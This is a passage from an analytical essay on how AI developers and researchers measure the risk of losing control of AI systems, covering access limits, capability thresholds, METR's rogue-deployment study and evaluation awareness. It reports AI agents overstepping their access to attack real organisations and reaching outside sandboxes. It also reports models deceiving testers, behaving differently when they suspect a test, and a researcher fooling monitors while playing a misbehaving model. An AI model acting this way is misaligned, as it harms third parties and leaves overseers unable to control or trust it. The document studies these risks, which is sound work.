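The three parts of the formula are also less independent than they look. An AI system that is better at hacking can reach servers it was never given access to, so the value in the first row of the table rises with ability. Cedar's "1 in 100,000" is the hardest number to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, testers would need about 300,000 runs with no attempts, and Cedar would have to behave in those runs as it does in real work.

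### Controlling what a system can reach

Stix and colleagues avoid the problem of measuring propensity. They argue that researchers do not yet understand well enough how a system's abilities and propensities contribute to loss of control, and that policymakers should start with three factors outside the model.

Deployment context is what the system is for and where it operates. An operator should ask whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the environment offers the system, such as a shell or a network connection. The operator should remove those the task does not need and consider everything the rest make possible. Permissions authorise the system to use its affordances, and the operator should grant as few as the task allows.

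The agent at the invoicing company needs a shell to run its tests but doesn't need the internet, so the company cuts off its internet access. The company can do this without knowing anything about the agent's motives. This would work well for Birch, because if it can't reach the other company's server, the expected number of break-ins is close to zero however often it is inclined to try. Losing internet access makes the agent less useful, though, and Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems wider access in more important settings.

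Recent incidents show the proposal's uses and limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected to the test, though no real-world harm resulted. Asking whether internet access was a necessary affordance, as Stix and colleagues propose, might have prevented this. AISI no longer switches on internet access by default.

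In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A review of the access Claude was meant to have would have found nothing wrong. It was also hard to establish afterwards which runs had been connected. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. Operators therefore have to test what access an agent actually has, in addition to planning it.

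The July attack on Hugging Face is the hardest test, because the agents obtained access that nobody had given them, on purpose or by mistake. When agents can do this, what they can reach depends on their hacking ability, which is one of the factors that Stix and colleagues set aside. Access controls that limit Birch may therefore not limit Cedar.

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access, resources and ability to cause loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so even perfect alignment would not remove the danger. They think society will probably reach this state unless it carefully manages the pressures leading to it. Society would then have to indefinitely prevent triggers from taking effect, through emergency plans, rules on acceptable deployments, testing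 and constant monitoring. They also warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed people into granting them more access.

Limits on access therefore work only while the system cannot break them, and hacking tests are a good way to find out how long that will be. Cyber thresholds help in judging the risk of losing control because they indicate how strong the containment has to be, but they don't measure how often the model will try to get past it.

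### Thresholds for loss of control itself

Developers also have provisions that address loss of control directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for AI self-improvement. It also has research categories without thresholds, including autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test) and undermining safeguards.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework goes further because it has to satisfy laws that cover loss of control. It borrows the EU Code's wording about directing, modifying or shutting down a model, and adds conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It also sets out three tiers.

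| Tier | How capable the model is | How well it can deceive or evade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow situations when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Has roughly the impact of an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades detection in various tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Can be stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

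OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. They are more relevant to loss of control than a cyber threshold is, because a model that excels at hacking but cannot deceive anybody would not reach Tier 3. But they still describe what a model can do, not what it tends to do. One Tier 2 example is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". Cedar could therefore reach Tier 3 without ever disobeying, and Birch could break into a server every week and still be in Tier 1.

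This approach is reasonable when monitoring cannot detect a model's evasion. Nobody can then measure how often the model evades control, so a developer has to base its precautions on ability. But the propensity of weaker models such as Birch to evade control can be measured, and it should have its own threshold.

Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and its argument about that risk uses all three parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It considers severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment "very unlikely". If such misalignment existed, however, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The case for safety therefore depends heavily on a judgement about propensity.

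In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests. Anthropic already knew that its models could hack, so this behaviour mattered mainly as evidence of what models would do with that ability.

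Anthropic has a separate threshold for self-improvement, which covers automated AI research and development. This matters for loss of control because a model that greatly speeds up AI research could produce successors faster than people can adapt their safeguards. Anthropic rated this risk low for Mythos 5.1, which it considered well below the level of its human researchers. METR (2026) examined the next version, Mythos 5.2, and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

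Stix and colleagues note that Google DeepMind committed in 2025 to assess abilities that could help a system "undermine human control". Under the third version of its framework, the company checks models for situational awareness and stealth, and has separate thresholds for models that accelerate or automate AI research. Like OpenAI, it measures ability. Neither its framework nor Anthropic's current policy has a threshold specifically for autonomous replication, although a model that can copy itself to computers its developer does not control would be among the hardest to stop.

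### Whether agents could run without permission

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed companies rather than single models. METR asked whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used these models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the method and findings.

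METR assessed ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary. An agent would need these skills to stay hidden, but a cyber benchmark with no defenders hardly tests them.

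To assess propensity, METR relied mostly on actual incidents and on cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

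METR also tested safeguards by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but had planned this in private notes, and monitors with access to those notes would have caught the attempt almost at once. METR found that the models of the time had to reason in writing to do anything difficult, so it concluded that monitors with access to that reasoning would be very hard for them to defeat.

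METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The July attack, two months later, fits this finding fairly well. OpenAI had started the runs itself, so the agents were not a rogue deployment in the full sense, but hundreds of them spent days on an operation that nobody at the company knew about. They did not survive a determined response. The words "active investigation" are important to the finding because, as the incident shows, agents that cannot withstand an investigation can still do a great deal before anyone begins one.

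METR's approach suits loss of control better than a cyber threshold does, because it assesses the agents together with the company's ability to notice and stop them. It also covers models that the company never releases. However, its reassurance about monitoring may not last. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening.

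### Nineteen studies of eight properties

Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of 19 published studies of eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole of that property, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

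| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Several independent demonstrations, mostly in artificial settings |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and pursuing the wrong goal in new settings | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments or both |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The most rigorous study found evidence against it |
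| Autonomous replication | Speculative | The two studies conflict |

Skill at hacking is not on the list, although a model might need it to replicate itself.

Uuk and colleagues conclude overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, so a very likely danger could get the same verdict if nobody had tested for it well. The main weakness was that no study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use. The collection probably leans towards positive findings, because Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence and striking results attract attention, yet it still supports only a weak verdict.

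The review appeared in October 2026, but its evidence covers only models available up to mid-2025, before the July attack and before any model had taken over one of AISI's simulated networks. Some of the verdicts would probably change now. For example, Uuk and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that reward hacking emerges under natural conditions. The July agents were not in an experiment about reward hacking, yet they attacked another company in pursuit of a score.

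More research may not raise every plausibility rating. Uuk and colleagues point out that the strongest evidence may be unobtainable for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would release a model onto the internet to see whether it could copy itself and survive. A regulator that waited for a rating of "highly plausible" might not act until after the event it was trying to prevent.

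### Can it escape, and will it?

A model's hacking ability can improve while its tendency to escape containment falls. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model is better at finding software flaws but less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Someone who compared the two models by hacking ability alone would have expected Mythos 5.2 to be more dangerous.

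*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind at Anthropic. The agent gets a routine task in an insecure sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. If the 3.1% comes from this test, it probably counts only the runs in which the model used what it had found. In that case, Mythos 5.2 may also have reached outside the sandbox in some of the other 96.9% of runs.

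The scenarios are designed to be tempting, so the rate is presumably lower in ordinary work. But even a low rate can still produce many cases when a company runs thousands of agents.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Operators can describe the sandbox and its rules to the model, give it a way to report weaknesses, and check its actions before they run. This supports Stix and colleagues' view that operators can reduce the risk without understanding the model's motives. It also means that a model's propensity is not fixed, so a rate measured under one set of instructions may not apply under another.

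### When a model suspects a test

In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 also reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) describes two ways a model that recognises a test can distort the result: it can underperform to hide its ability, or it can act more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would. Both make the model look less dangerous.

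The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 did either. It doesn't even show that the model can recognise a test, because a model that always suspected a test would score just as high. The important measures are how often the model suspects a test during real work and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour.

Suppose a model oversteps in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, testers will see it overstep in 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20%, or about 1.8% of runs. The rate will be the same in real work if the model is equally suspicious there. But if it is suspicious in only 5% of real work, it will overstep in 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20%, or about 19% of runs, which is more than ten times the rate measured in testing.

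Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to test whether they would sabotage safety research. The study also examined whether the models could tell such tests from real deployment. When AISI later tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither attempted sabotage spontaneously, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

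The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can convert the 3.1% into an estimate for real work. Anthropic has acknowledged that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

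Models may also be most likely to suspect a test in the scenarios that matter most for judging loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The rate was much higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy.

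Test awareness weakens the evidence from good results more than from bad ones. A model that wrongly believes its victims are simulated still does them just as much harm. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI researchers reran the test in simulation to examine whether such a belief excuses an attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model writes about simulations.

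This creates a practical problem for companies that have signed the EU Code. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the Code requires rigorous evaluations, methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and safety margins that allow for uncertainty. A developer cannot sensibly choose the margin without knowing how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release can no longer be the main basis for control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing their authorisation regularly. These measures would provide evidence from real work, but too late to prevent an agent from escaping during a test.

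Hacking tests suffer less from this problem, because a successful attack proves ability whatever the model believed about its target. Developers therefore have much better evidence for a Critical rating than for any claim that a model will behave safely. This is a good reason to keep cyber thresholds, even though they leave out much of the risk.
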